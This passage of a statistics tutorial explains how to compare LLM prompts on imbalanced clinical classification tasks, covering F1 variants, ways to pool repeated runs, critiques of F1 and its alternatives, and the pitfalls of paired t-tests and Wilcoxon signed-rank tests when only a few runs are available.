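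A method that gives every patient the same answer is said to collapse to one class. In the Dutch study, prompt-based models had to label each symptom as present, absent or not reported, and for most symptoms they gave every note the same label. Such a model has a recall of 1 for that label and 0 for the other two, which averages to .33, the recall the researchers found. If the label applies to a share s of the notes, macro-F1 is 2s / (3(1 + s)), which is about .29 if the label fits 75% of the notes and .02 if it fits 3%. The published macro-F1 scores ranged from .02 to .30 with an average of .08, so they mostly reflect which label the model happened to give. These were small Dutch models that the researchers had adapted to answer prompts, and current chat models are much less likely to fail in this way on a simple task.

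If a prompt fails in some runs and works in others, its scores form two clusters. In the constructed example, the F1 scores would be either near .6 or 0, and the mean would not be close to the score of any run. Random sampling of words is unlikely to cause this, because the model answers separately for each patient. A cause that affects the whole run is more likely, such as a bad set of examples drawn for a few-shot prompt or a program that counts every unexpected answer as "no".

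These features matter because the paired t-test assumes roughly normal differences between runs, and ties complicate the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Keller, Mariethoz and Bengio (2004), in *Significance Tests for Bizarre Measures in 2-Class Classification Tasks*, pointed out that most significance tests in machine learning assume a score that adds up the errors on each example. This is true of accuracy but not of F1.

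### Binary, macro, micro and weighted F1

"F1" can refer to several calculations. Binary F1 covers one class, usually the positive cases. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight, while weighted F1 weights each score by the size of its class. Micro-F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes, then applies the F1 formula once to the totals. When each patient gets exactly one label, every error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so micro-F1 equals accuracy.

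| Measure | Always "no" | Prompt A, run 1 | Prompt B, run 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, patients with the condition | 0 | .600 | .645 |
| F1, patients without it | .919 | .929 | .935 |
| Macro-F1 | .459 | .765 | .790 |
| Weighted F1 | .781 | .880 | .891 |
| Micro-F1 (accuracy) | .850 | .880 | .890 |

Prompt B's first run finds two more positive cases than prompt A's, with the same number of false positives. These two cases raise binary F1 by .045, macro-F1 by .025, and weighted or micro-F1 by about .01. A reader who sees only "F1 = .88" could think prompt A is a very good classifier, although it misses 12 of the 30 patients who have the condition.

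Weighted F1 therefore has much the same weakness as accuracy on imbalanced data. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) argues that weighting by class size rewards a method for shifting its answers toward the common classes. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022), about recognizing fleeting facial expressions, scored one model with several versions of F1, and the micro and weighted versions made it look better than macro-F1 did.

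A mix-up between versions of F1 can go unnoticed. Shin and colleagues also tested a conventional classifier, a support vector machine, on 31 newer participants, 15 of whom had Parkinson disease. The published accuracy of .484 and the precision figures match a classifier that diagnosed all 31 with the disease. Its macro-F1 would be .33, but the table gives .484, which equals the accuracy and therefore the micro-F1.

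"Macro-F1" has two definitions. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that some papers average the F1 scores of the classes, while others average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. The second formula never gives a lower score than the first, and the gap can reach .5. The two scores are equal only if precision equals recall in every class, apart from special cases such as a class with no correct answers.

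Prompt A's first run has equal precision and recall, so both formulas give .765. The formulas give different results for the method in the prevalence table, whose precision is far below its recall when the condition is rare. At 5% prevalence, its macro-F1 is .687 by the first formula and .732 by the second. This gap of .044 is about as large as the difference in mean F1 between prompts A and B.

Opitz and Burst also showed that the two formulas can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. They recommend averaging the per-class F1 scores, because the other formula gives higher scores to classifiers that make mostly one type of error, and classifiers are more likely to do this on imbalanced data. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) traces the other formula back to a 2009 paper and lists studies that used it as late as 2022.

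Readers can sometimes work out which formula a study used from its error counts. Shin and colleagues published .910 for GPT-4o-mini, and their counts give .910 by the first formula and .918 by the second.

### Three ways to combine runs

Researchers with five runs can average the five F1 scores, calculate one F1 from the combined counts, or take a majority vote for each patient and calculate F1 from the votes.

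In cross-validation, researchers split a dataset into parts called folds and test on each fold a classifier trained on the others. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, by Forman and Scholz, gives an example in which the overall F1 depends on how the folds' results are combined. It has four folds and 15 positive cases among 1,504 documents. The F1 scores of the folds were 100%, 89%, 38% and 50%, which average 69%. Computing F1 from the average precision and average recall gave 73%, and computing it from the pooled counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives gave 58%.

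In Forman and Scholz's second example, the classifier made no positive predictions in one fold. Counting that fold's F1 as 0 gave an average of 67%, leaving the fold out gave 89%, and pooling the counts from all folds gave 77%. They then simulated a classifier with a known F1 a million times, and only pooling was almost free of bias. Averaging the fold scores gave results that were too low, because F1 rises steeply when there are few true positives and more slowly after that. One true positive too few therefore lowers a fold's F1 more than one too many raises it.

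Their recommendation applies only partly to repeated runs. Each fold holds different patients and perhaps a handful of positive cases, while each run covers the whole test set. In the constructed example, prompt A's five runs have 89 true positives and 63 false positives in total. Pooling the runs gives an F1 of .5894, almost the same as the mean of the five F1 scores, .5893.

The rules for combining F1 across runs give different results if one run fails. Suppose four runs each have 18 true positives and 12 false positives, and a fifth answers "no" for everyone. The mean F1 is .480, pooling the counts gives .533, and dropping the failed run gives .600. A paper could report any of these as "F1 over five runs".

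*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that, for folds, the average describes a randomly chosen fold, while the pooled figure describes a randomly chosen patient. For repeated runs, the mean describes the performance a hospital should expect if it queries the model once per patient. A majority vote describes a different system, which queries the model several times per patient.

The majority-vote score depends on each patient's answers across the runs, so the run scores alone are not enough to calculate it. Prompt A's five runs found positive patients 89 times in total. If 29 patients were each found three times, the vote would identify 29 of the 30. If ten patients were found every time and the other 20 at most twice each, the vote would identify only ten. Real data lie well inside these extremes because most patients get the same answer every time.

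A majority vote can score higher or lower than the average run because it counts each patient as entirely right or entirely wrong, whatever share of the runs was correct. The difference is small for LLaMA 3.1 8B. Its mean macro-F1 over 30 runs would be about .981 if the person whose label changes has Parkinson disease, and the majority vote gives .986. The published score of .987 matches the majority vote up to rounding, although Shin and colleagues describe calculating the score for each run.

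### Criticism of F1

Medical statisticians have recently argued for dropping F1 in some settings. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 performance measures for models that estimate the probability of a condition, using two criteria. First, a measure should be proper, which means that a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score. Second, it should either describe only statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of different errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both, and the final journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), reached the same conclusion.

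Van Calster and colleagues illustrated the first problem with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. In data on 894 women, the model's estimates were too low, but correcting them made F1 worse. The decision threshold classed a woman as high-risk if her estimated probability was at least 10%. At that threshold, the correction raised sensitivity but lowered specificity and precision.

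The 10% threshold reflects a judgment that surgeons should accept up to nine unnecessary major operations to treat one cancer properly. With F1, by the step sizes given earlier, one more true positive offsets (2 − F1) / F1 false positives, which is 2.3 at an F1 of .6 and 1.2 at an F1 of .9. This ratio depends only on the F1 score, not on how much a missed diagnosis harms the patient.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, which is

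TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

for N patients and a decision threshold t. Suppose a third prompt in the constructed example found 26 of the 30 positive cases with 40 false positives. Its F1 would be .54, lower than the .60 of prompt A's first run. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit would be .108 against .083 for prompt A. A clinic that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the third prompt, even though it has the lower F1.

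Van Calster and colleagues were writing about models that output probabilities. Their first criterion matters less for a prompt that returns only "yes" or "no", because there are no probabilities for F1 to distort. Their objection that F1 ignores true negatives is also weaker when two prompts classify the same patients, because each lost true negative is an extra false positive, which F1 counts. The objection has more force for comparisons between test sets with different prevalences.

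Forman and Scholz defend F1 because accuracy undervalues performance on small classes. In their review of F1, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) find little theoretical justification for the harmonic mean and consider F1's focus on one class unsuitable for classification in general, but they also advise on how to use F1 effectively. A focus on one class is easier to defend when the purpose is to find patients with a condition.

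For prompt comparisons, the strongest criticism of F1 is that it ignores whether missed cases or false alarms are more serious. F1 is a reasonable summary when they are about equally serious, but otherwise a higher F1 is weak evidence that a prompt is better for patients.

### Alternatives to F1

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is .5 for a method that gives everyone the same answer. It does not depend on prevalence, so the method in the prevalence table scores .85 in all three rows. But a few patients still affect it just as much. In the constructed example, one missed positive case lowers it by .017 and one false positive by .003, because there are 30 positive patients and 170 negative ones. Giving both classes equal weight also implies a judgment about how serious each type of error is, one that Van Calster and colleagues consider almost never right in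 medicine.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the method's answers and the correct ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts and ranges from −1 to 1. It stays the same if the two class labels are swapped, whereas prompt A's F1 changes from .600 to .929. In the first run, prompt A has an MCC of .529 and prompt B has .581. But MCC also depends on prevalence, falling from .70 to .62 to .45 across the three rows of the prevalence table, and it is undefined when a method predicts only one class. Van Calster and colleagues add that its value is hard to interpret.

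Two other measures need a score that ranks patients, such as a probability or confidence score for each. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of .5 at any prevalence. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision over all levels of recall, and its value under random guessing roughly equals the prevalence.

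Some researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC for imbalanced data because they think AUROC makes models look too good. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, since the two measure different things and AUPRC has no clear interpretation. Results in *REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) support their view. GPT-4o's AUPRC was .77 for predicting which intensive-care patients had entered the unit within 12 hours of reaching the hospital, and .70 for predicting which would die in the hospital. The first result looks better, but 69.5% of patients had entered the unit early and only 27% died. The AUROC was .55 for early admission, barely better than guessing, and .82 for death.

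A model's confidence ratings can show ability that is not apparent from its yes/no answers. When Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its confidence, its AUROC was about .83, even though it missed roughly half of the patients with a diagnosis. Counting a patient as positive at a confidence slightly below .5 raised its recall from 52% to 65%. Two prompts with different F1 scores may therefore rank patients equally well and differ only in how readily the model answers "yes", and researchers cannot detect this if they record only the yes/no answers.

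Hicks, Strumke and colleagues (2022) conclude in *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* that no single metric captures everything that matters about a medical model, which is why papers typically report several. For a small yes/no comparison, the most useful results to report are sensitivity and specificity, each with a confidence interval, and the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Readers can calculate every other threshold-based measure from these counts and decide for themselves how to weigh false positives against false negatives.

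Prompt A's first run has a sensitivity of 18 / 30 = .60, with a 95% interval from .42 to .75 by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. Its specificity is 158 / 170 = .93, with an interval from .88 to .96. The sensitivity interval is about four times as wide because it is based on only 30 patients.

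## The paired t-test applied to scores from repeated runs

The paired t-test is a common way to get a p-value from two columns of run scores. It is a run-level test, which means that its data points are the scores of whole runs. The researcher matches each run of A with a run of B, subtracts one score from the other, and calculates

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n),

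where n is the number of pairs. The denominator is the standard error of the mean difference, so t is the number of standard errors between the observed mean and zero. The p-value comes from a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, a number that sets how thick the distribution's tails are. A two-sided test counts large differences in either direction.

With hundreds of pairs, a t of 1.96 gives p = .05. The threshold has to be higher with only a handful of pairs, because the standard deviation is then a poor estimate and often comes out too small, which inflates t. William Sealy Gosset, who published as "Student", worked this out in 1908. Gosset checked his result on body measurements of 3,000 criminals, divided at random into 750 samples of four (De Winter, 2013, *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*).

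| Pairs of runs (n) | Degrees of freedom | t needed for p < .05, two-sided | Smallest significant mean difference, in standard deviations of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.26 | .72 |

A researcher who used 1.96 throughout would have a Type I error rate of about 19% with three pairs and 12% with five.

In the constructed example, B's F1 exceeds A's by .045, .056, .043, .044 and .027 in the five rows. These differences have a mean of .043 and a standard deviation of .0106. The standard error is .0106 / √5 = .0047, so t = 9.1 and p is about .0008. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is .030 to .056.

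The calculation behind this apparently overwhelming evidence for B assumes that the two runs in each pair belong together, which is not true in the example. It also assumes that the five differences are independent of one another and come from a normal distribution.

### What makes two runs a pair

Pairing helps when the two scores in a pair tend to be high together and low together, because subtraction then removes the variation that they share:

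variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

If the covariance between the paired scores is zero, pairing does not reduce the variance of their differences, and if it is negative, the differences vary more than they would if the scores were unrelated. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) derives this result for simulations in which two policies run from the same random seed. Sharing seeds is an old technique in simulation, known as common random numbers.

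Two runs therefore form a pair if they share something that affects their scores and that changes from one pair to the next. The 200 patients do not meet this condition because all ten runs use them, so run 1 of A has as much in common with run 4 of B as with run 1 of B.

The worked examples in a few-shot prompt can be a basis for pairing runs. A researcher might draw five sets of examples and use the first set in run 1 of both prompts, the second in run 2, and so on. If the first set is good, it probably raises both prompts' scores in run 1.

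Repeated runs can also use different samples of test items. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) measured how much typing and speech errors in the input harm a model's performance. Each of five seeds determined which test items the model saw and how they were worded, and the clean and altered versions within a seed used the same items. The paper calculated one difference per seed and a t interval from the five differences, which is a sound use of the method.

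A shared seed that only controls the model's word choice is a weaker basis for pairing runs. For example, prompt A might give "yes" a probability of 60% for a borderline patient, and prompt B 65%. If the software uses the same random number for both prompts, the answers differ only when that number falls between 0.60 and 0.65, which happens 5% of the time, compared with 47% for separate random numbers. Sharing the seed would cancel most of the noise for a one-word answer. With chain-of-thought prompts, the two texts soon diverge, and the same random numbers then apply to unrelated choices. A shared seed also has no effect if the service ignores it.

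"Seed" has a different meaning in *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning under uncertainty. Each seed fixed the starting state and noise of one simulated episode, and every method ran on the same episodes (40 per environment in the main comparison). A seed there corresponds to a patient in a clinical study, so a test on those pairs is closer to a patient-level test than to a test on five F1 scores.

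Runs can also be paired by time. A researcher who finishes all of A's runs on Monday and all of B's on Thursday may mistake a change in the provider's system for a difference between prompts. Running A and B back to back five times spreads any such change across both prompts and makes the pairs genuine, because the two runs in each are matched in time.

### Pairing the same ten scores differently

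The two runs in each row of the constructed example are not real pairs, so any of the 120 ways to match five runs with five would be equally defensible. The mean difference is .043 in every matching, but the standard deviation of the differences varies.

| Matching | Standard deviation of the differences | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | .0106 | 9.1 | .0008 |
| A sorted upwards, B sorted downwards | .0348 | 2.76 | .051 |
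| Both sorted upwards | .0029 | 33.4 | .000005 |
| No matching (unpaired t-test) | | 3.85 | .005 |

Reordering the same scores changes the p-value by a factor of up to about 10,000. Only one of the 120 matchings, shown in the second row, has a p-value above .05, so in this example the order affects the strength of the evidence but rarely whether the difference is significant. The listed order gives a t-statistic of 9.1 because the two columns happen to have a correlation of .82. Five pairs of unrelated runs would show a correlation that high only about 4% of the time.

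The appropriate test here is the unpaired one, which treats the ten runs as two separate groups:

t = difference between the means / √(variance of A / n + variance of B / n).

The unpaired t-test has 2n − 2 = 8 degrees of freedom, a threshold of 2.31, and a p-value of about .005. This p-value is about six times the paired test's .0008, but it is still strong evidence that B has the higher average F1 on these 200 patients.

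The paired test is still valid when the matching is arbitrary, provided that the researcher fixes it before seeing the scores. Differences between unrelated runs are still independent, and the Type I error rate stays at 5%. The test loses power, however, because it has four degrees of freedom instead of the unpaired test's eight. Choosing the matching after seeing the scores makes the test invalid, because a researcher who sorts both columns can get a tiny p-value from almost any two sets of scores.

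De Winter simulated the paired test with three pairs and a true gap of two standard deviations between the groups. Power passed 80% only when the correlation within pairs was above .8. By the variance formula above, a correlation of .5 makes the standard deviation of the differences equal to that of the scores. The paired test then has a power of 47% in de Winter's tables, compared with 46% for the unpaired test. With three runs, pairing therefore increases power only if the correlation is above roughly .5, and few prompt studies report the correlation between their runs.

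Researchers sometimes use an unpaired test when they could have paired the runs. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses Welch's t-test, an unpaired test that allows the two groups to have different variances, to compare two versions of a small model trained with the same three seeds. The test gave p-values between .003 and .008 on four measures. A rank test related to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test cannot give a p-value below .10 on the same six runs.

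### Independence between runs

The t-test's standard error shrinks with √n because the test assumes that the differences are independent. Separate requests to a model sample their output independently, so this assumption is roughly right for a researcher who wants to know which prompt is better on the patients in the test set. It fails if something drifts during the runs, as one Google model's labels did between days in Suzuki's study. Three runs from one day and two from the next would then contain less information than five independent runs.

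Much of the current practice comes from studies that train models, where a new seed produces a new model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats training seeds as the units of replication and points out that its 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent seeds. A prompt comparison involves no retraining, so five runs of prompt A are five sets of answers from the same model using the same prompt. They differ only because of the random choice of words and whatever else changes between requests.

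Repeated runs also share their test questions. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which compares training methods over eight paired seeds, addresses this by defining its target as the average difference between two methods across training seeds on one fixed set of questions. A clinical study could likewise define its target as the average difference between A and B on these 200 patients, and a t-test on independent runs would then be legitimate. The p-value would still provide very little evidence about how A and B compare on the next 200 patients.

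### Skewed, discrete and outlying differences

Researchers check normality more often than the test's other assumptions, but they can hardly check it with only a few runs. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) applied the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard test of normality, to the differences between several prompting methods and a baseline, and judged 32 combinations normal and 28 not. The same test on the five differences in the constructed example gives a statistic of .91. Only a value below .76 would reject normality at the 5% level, so almost any five numbers without a glaring outlier would pass.

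De Winter simulated 100,000 samples for each condition and applied the one-sample t-test, which is equivalent to a paired t-test when applied to the paired differences. With normal data, the Type I error rate was 5% at n = 2, 3 and 5, so a small n does not by itself inflate the Type I error rate, but it does limit power. A true mean difference of one standard deviation gave a significant result in 18% of samples of three and 40% of samples of five. For two standard deviations, the figures were 47% and 91%.

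Strong skew can raise the false positive rate. De Winter used a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail on one side, shifted so that its mean was zero. The one-sample test gave a false positive in 15.3% of samples of three and 13.9% of samples of 15, so going from three runs to ten probably would not help much.

Fifteen percent is likely too pessimistic for most prompt comparisons. If A's and B's scores follow the same distribution, however skewed, a difference of +.02 is as likely as one of −.02, so the skew cancels. In de Winter's simulations, the unpaired test on two equally skewed groups of three had a Type I error rate of 3.4%. The problem arises when two prompts have the same average but differently shaped distributions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* makes this point about another test on paired seeds, which flips the signs of the differences. That test needs the differences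 to be symmetric around zero, and equal means don't guarantee this.

The paired t-test can be especially misleading when a prompt occasionally collapses. Suppose A's F1 is very close to .60 in every run, while B's is very close to .62 in 30 runs out of 31 and 0 in the other, where it answers "no" for everyone. Both prompts have a mean F1 of .60. But in about 85% of five-run comparisons, B never collapses and beats A in every run by nearly the same margin, so the p-value is tiny because the data contain no sign of the collapse.

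When the rare failure does appear, the test errs in the other direction. If A's fifth run in the constructed example scored 0 instead of .586, the fifth difference would become .613 and the mean difference would rise from .043 to .160. But the standard deviation would rise from .011 to .253, so t would fall from 9.1 to 1.42 and p would rise from .0008 to .23. B's average lead would be larger than before but no longer statistically significant. As a single outlying difference grows without limit, t approaches 1 whatever the number of runs. This is one situation in which a rank-based test has an advantage.

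Discrete scores distort the t-test less than one might expect. Suppose two equally good prompts agree on every patient except one borderline case, which each classifies correctly in half of its runs. The difference in each run is then +1, 0 or −1 patients, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. With three runs, the t-test reaches significance at the 5% level only if all three differences are +1 or all three are −1, which happens about 3% of the time. With five runs, the rate is about 2%. Both rates are below 5%, so the test is, if anything, too cautious here. However, in one case out of eight, all three differences are 0 and t is undefined (0 / 0).

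De Winter sees no objection in principle to a t-test on as few as two observations, as long as the expected effect is large, but he warns that a significant result is then less likely to reflect a real effect. If half of all tested effects are real and those are one standard deviation in size, a significant unpaired test reflects a real effect about 65% of the time with two observations per group, against 95% with 100 per group. Prompt studies often test small changes in wording, so the 65% figure is the relevant one.

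### Nearly identical runs

Because t has the standard deviation of the differences in its denominator, it can be very large when the differences barely vary between runs, even if they are tiny. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a small data set that shows how sensitive the test is to this variation. They compared two ways of choosing training examples for a language model, with three paired training seeds, and the differences in score were .035, .033 and .002. The mean is .023 and the standard deviation .0185, so t is about 2.2, well short of the critical value of 4.30. The 95% interval runs from −.023 to .069, and Afrin and Shihab rightly conclude that the pilot shows neither a benefit nor the absence of one.

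If the third difference had been .034, the mean would have risen by less than half, to .034. The standard deviation would have fallen to .001, giving a t of about 59 and a p of about .0003. With three runs, the result depends heavily on how close the third difference is to the first two.

Published comparisons get large t values in this way. *RealGuard* (2026) tests a safety filter for language models at three model sizes, with three training runs each, against the published score of an earlier filter. F1 was .96 to 1.76 percentage points higher, with t between 12.6 and 15.6 and p-values of about .004 to .006. These figures imply that the three runs at each size had a standard deviation of only .12 to .20 points.

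*RealGuard* states that its test also treats the earlier filter's score as a fixed number. That score came from a training run too, and another run might have scored differently. If the earlier filter varies as much as the new one, the standard error doubles and the p-values rise fourfold, to between .016 and .024. The gains would still be significant.

A single patient can produce the same effect in a clinical test set. In a variant of the constructed example, prompt A has 18 true positives and 12 false positives in four runs, and one extra false positive in the fifth. Prompt B has 19 true positives and 12 false positives in every run, so its only consistent advantage is one more correctly identified patient. The differences in F1 are .023 four times and .033 once, which gives t = 12.7 and p = .0002. This p-value is smaller than in the original example, where B found an average of 1.8 more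 patients per run.

The arithmetic is correct, and so is the conclusion in the narrow sense that B would almost certainly keep finding that patient. But a hospital choosing between the prompts learns only that B does better on one note. Lowering the temperature makes such a result more likely, because it reduces the variance between runs and leaves the difference between the prompts in place. In the limit, every run is identical and the standard deviation is 0, as it was for four models in Shin and colleagues' Parkinson disease study. A t-test between any two of them would divide by zero and, depending on the software, return an infinite t, a p-value of 0 or an error message.

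A reader who sees a mean difference of .02 with a standard deviation of .001 should therefore check the counts. If .02 corresponds to one patient, the p-value provides no further useful information.

### Overlapping data splits

Machine-learning researchers faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, when they compared learning algorithms on small data sets. They often split the data at random into a training set (typically two thirds) and a test set, trained both algorithms, and recorded the difference in error rate. They repeated this about 30 times with new random splits, then ran a paired t-test on the differences. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, pointed out that the differences are not independent, because the same examples appear in many of the test sets and many of the training sets.

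Dietterich simulated two algorithms with the same overall error rate, each better on one half of the population. A small data set drawn at random usually contains more cases from one half than the other, which makes one algorithm look better. Every new split of that data set shows the same apparent advantage, and the t-test counts each split as further evidence. The Type I error rate was far above 5% and rose with the number of splits, and Dietterich concluded that this test "should never be employed".

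Dietterich also examined ten-fold cross-validation, in which the ten test sets do not overlap but any two training sets share most of their data. A t-test on the ten differences had a Type I error rate up to twice the target. He recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that a researcher can run only once, and proposed five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation with a modified t statistic for those that can run ten times. He called his conclusions tentative because his experiments on real data involved two algorithms and three data sets.

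Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out how large the error is. Suppose that J differences have the same variance and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The ordinary t-test estimates the variance of their mean as the sample variance times 1/J. The correct multiplier is

1/J + ρ / (1 − ρ).

The second term does not shrink as J grows, which is why extra splits made Dietterich's results worse. The correlation is hard to estimate from the data, so Nadeau and Bengio approximated it by the share of the data in the test set. The multiplier then becomes 1/J + (test set size / training set size). With 30 splits and a third of the data held out, the multiplier increases 16-fold, from 1/30 to 1/30 + 1/2. The standard error is therefore four times as large, and t is a quarter of what the ordinary formula gives.

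The test data were 500 small data sets of 300 examples each, with two classifiers adjusted to perform equally well. The uncorrected test rejected the null hypothesis far too often, while the corrected test's rejection rate stayed at or only slightly above its target. The correction needs no extra computation, and the machine-learning toolkit Weka includes it as *PairedCorrectedTTester*.

Some few-shot studies reproduce the old design almost exactly. Suppose a researcher has 200 labeled patients, and each run draws ten of them as worked examples and tests on the other 190. Any two test sets then share about 95% of their patients. With five runs, Nadeau and Bengio's multiplier would be 1/5 + 190/10 = 19.2 instead of 0.2, which would make the standard error nearly ten times as large. That factor is only a rough guide, because their approximation was meant for algorithms that learn from much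 larger training sets, but the ordinary t-test on such runs plainly understates the uncertainty about results on new patients.

Runs that all use the same 200 patients overlap completely. With no training set, the ratio of test to training data is undefined, but the general formula still applies. The variances assumed earlier for the difference in accuracy were .03 between patients and .02 between runs. If the random selection of test patients is counted as a source of variance, the correlation between the differences in any two runs is .03 / (.03 + .02) = .6. For five runs the multiplier is 1/5 + .6/.4 = 1.7 instead of .2. The standard error for new patients is therefore √(1.7/.2) ≈ 2.9 times the one in the t-test, which matches the ratio of .0130 to .0045 calculated earlier.

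A researcher cannot estimate that correlation from the ten F1 scores, because it takes each patient's own results.

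## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test applied to scores from repeated runs

Researchers who doubt that their run scores are normally distributed often replace the t-test with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the signs of the paired differences and the order of their sizes, but not the sizes themselves. Frank Wilcoxon, a chemist, published it in 1945, when researchers did such calculations by hand. Significance's *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non-parametric path* quotes the aim of his rank methods as "a rapid approximate idea of the significance of the differences".

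### How the test works

1. Subtract A's score from B's in each pair.
2. Drop every pair with a difference of zero, and let n be the number of pairs left.
3. Rank the differences by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest. Tied differences share the average of their ranks.
4. Add up the ranks of the positive differences to get W+, and the ranks of the negative ones to get W−. The two sums always total n(n + 1)/2.
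5. Compare the smaller sum with the values it would take if the null hypothesis were true.

Under the null hypothesis, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. There are 2ⁿ ways to attach plus and minus signs to n ranks, and all of them are equally probable. The two-sided p-value is the share of these patterns in which the smaller sum is no larger than the observed one. Three pairs give eight patterns:

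| Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | W+ | W− | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 6 | 0 | .25 |
| − | + | + | 5 | 1 | .50 |
| + | − | + | 4 | 2 | .75 |
| + | + | − | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| − | − | + | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| − | + | − | 2 | 4 | .75 |
| + | − | − | 1 | 5 | .50 |
| − | − | − | 0 | 6 | .25 |

In the constructed example, B's F1 exceeds A's by .045, .056, .043, .044 and .027, so the ranks are 4, 5, 2, 3 and 1. All five differences are positive, which makes W+ 15 and W− 0. Only two of the 32 possible sign patterns are this extreme, all plus and all minus, so p = 2/32 = .0625. The t-test gave p = .0008 for the same differences.

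### The smallest attainable p-value

The most extreme results are those in which every difference has the same sign. Two of the 2ⁿ sign patterns, all positive and all negative, meet this condition, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

| Pairs | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p | Smallest one-sided p | Largest opposing rank sum with two-sided p < .05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | .25 | .125 | none |
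| 4 | 16 | .125 | .0625 | none |
| 5 | 32 | .0625 | .031 | none |
| 6 | 64 | .031 | .016 | 0 |
| 7 | 128 | .016 | .008 | 2 |
| 8 | 256 | .008 | .004 | 3 |
| 9 | 512 | .004 | .002 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | .002 | .001 | 8 |

With five runs per prompt, a two-sided test can therefore never reach p = .05. If B had scored .95 in every run of the constructed example, p would still be .0625. *Nonparametric tests* (2014), a statistics column in Nature Methods, notes that coarse p-values limit the performance of rank tests in small samples.

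With six paired runs, a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test can reach p < .05 only if all six differences favor the same method. Even if method B beat method A in 90% of paired runs, it would win all six only 53% of the time. With seven runs, the test can still reach p < .05 when one run favors the other method, provided that run's difference is the smallest or second smallest in absolute size.

Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, applied the test to results from seven matched random seeds and calculated p-values by counting all 128 sign patterns. Three of their comparisons of two training setups had p-values of .031, .031 and .047. With seven pairs, these values correspond to smaller rank sums of 1, 1 and 2, so in each comparison one seed's difference had the opposite sign from the other six. They also corrected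 for 24 tests, which required a p-value below .0021, a threshold that no result from seven seeds could meet.

A one-sided test counts only the patterns that favor one prompt, which halves the smallest attainable p-value. The five runs in the constructed example would then give p = .031. A one-sided test is legitimate if the researcher chose the direction before seeing any scores and would treat a worse result for B the same as no difference. A hospital might meet both conditions if it already uses A and will switch only if B is better. A researcher who looks at which prompt is ahead and then tests in that direction has a Type I error rate of 6.25% with five runs, not 3.1%.

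Some research questions call for a one-sided test. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova et al., 2026) used a one-sided signed-rank test to check whether language models classify tabular data better than random guessing, which has an AUROC of .5. However, the paper also replaced any AUROC below .5 with 1 minus that value, on the grounds that a user could reverse the classifier's answers. If the replacement came before the test, no difference could be negative, and a model that guessed at random would pass the test too.

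### Zeros and ties

Two runs can have the same score, especially on a small test set. A's third run and B's fifth both have 19 true positives and 13 false positives, so both have an F1 of .613. The example puts them in different rows, but the rows are arbitrary. Any matching that pairs them has one difference of zero, which leaves four pairs and a smallest possible p of .125.

The other runs of B all beat every run of A. Of the 120 ways to match the runs, 24 therefore give p = .125 and the remaining 96 give p = .0625. The signed-rank p-value depends much less on the matching than the t-test's does, but no matching brings it below .05.

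The differences in accuracy include a zero and ties even with the runs paired as listed. B classifies 2, 3, 3, 2 and 0 more patients correctly than A in the five rows. After dropping the zero, the researcher ranks the two differences of 2 as 1.5 each and the two differences of 3 as 3.5 each. All four are positive, so p is again .125. Each dropped zero doubles the smallest attainable p-value. Ties among the nonzero differences do not change it, because the most extreme result is still the one in which all the differences have the same sign.

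Dropping zeros can have a strange effect. Suppose that in ten runs B wins eight, ties one, and loses one by the largest margin of all. The p-value depends on what happens to the tied run:

| Tied run | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| B wins it by a hair | .084 |
| Kept in the ranking (Pratt's method) | .094 |
| A wins it by a hair | .105 |
| Dropped | .129 |

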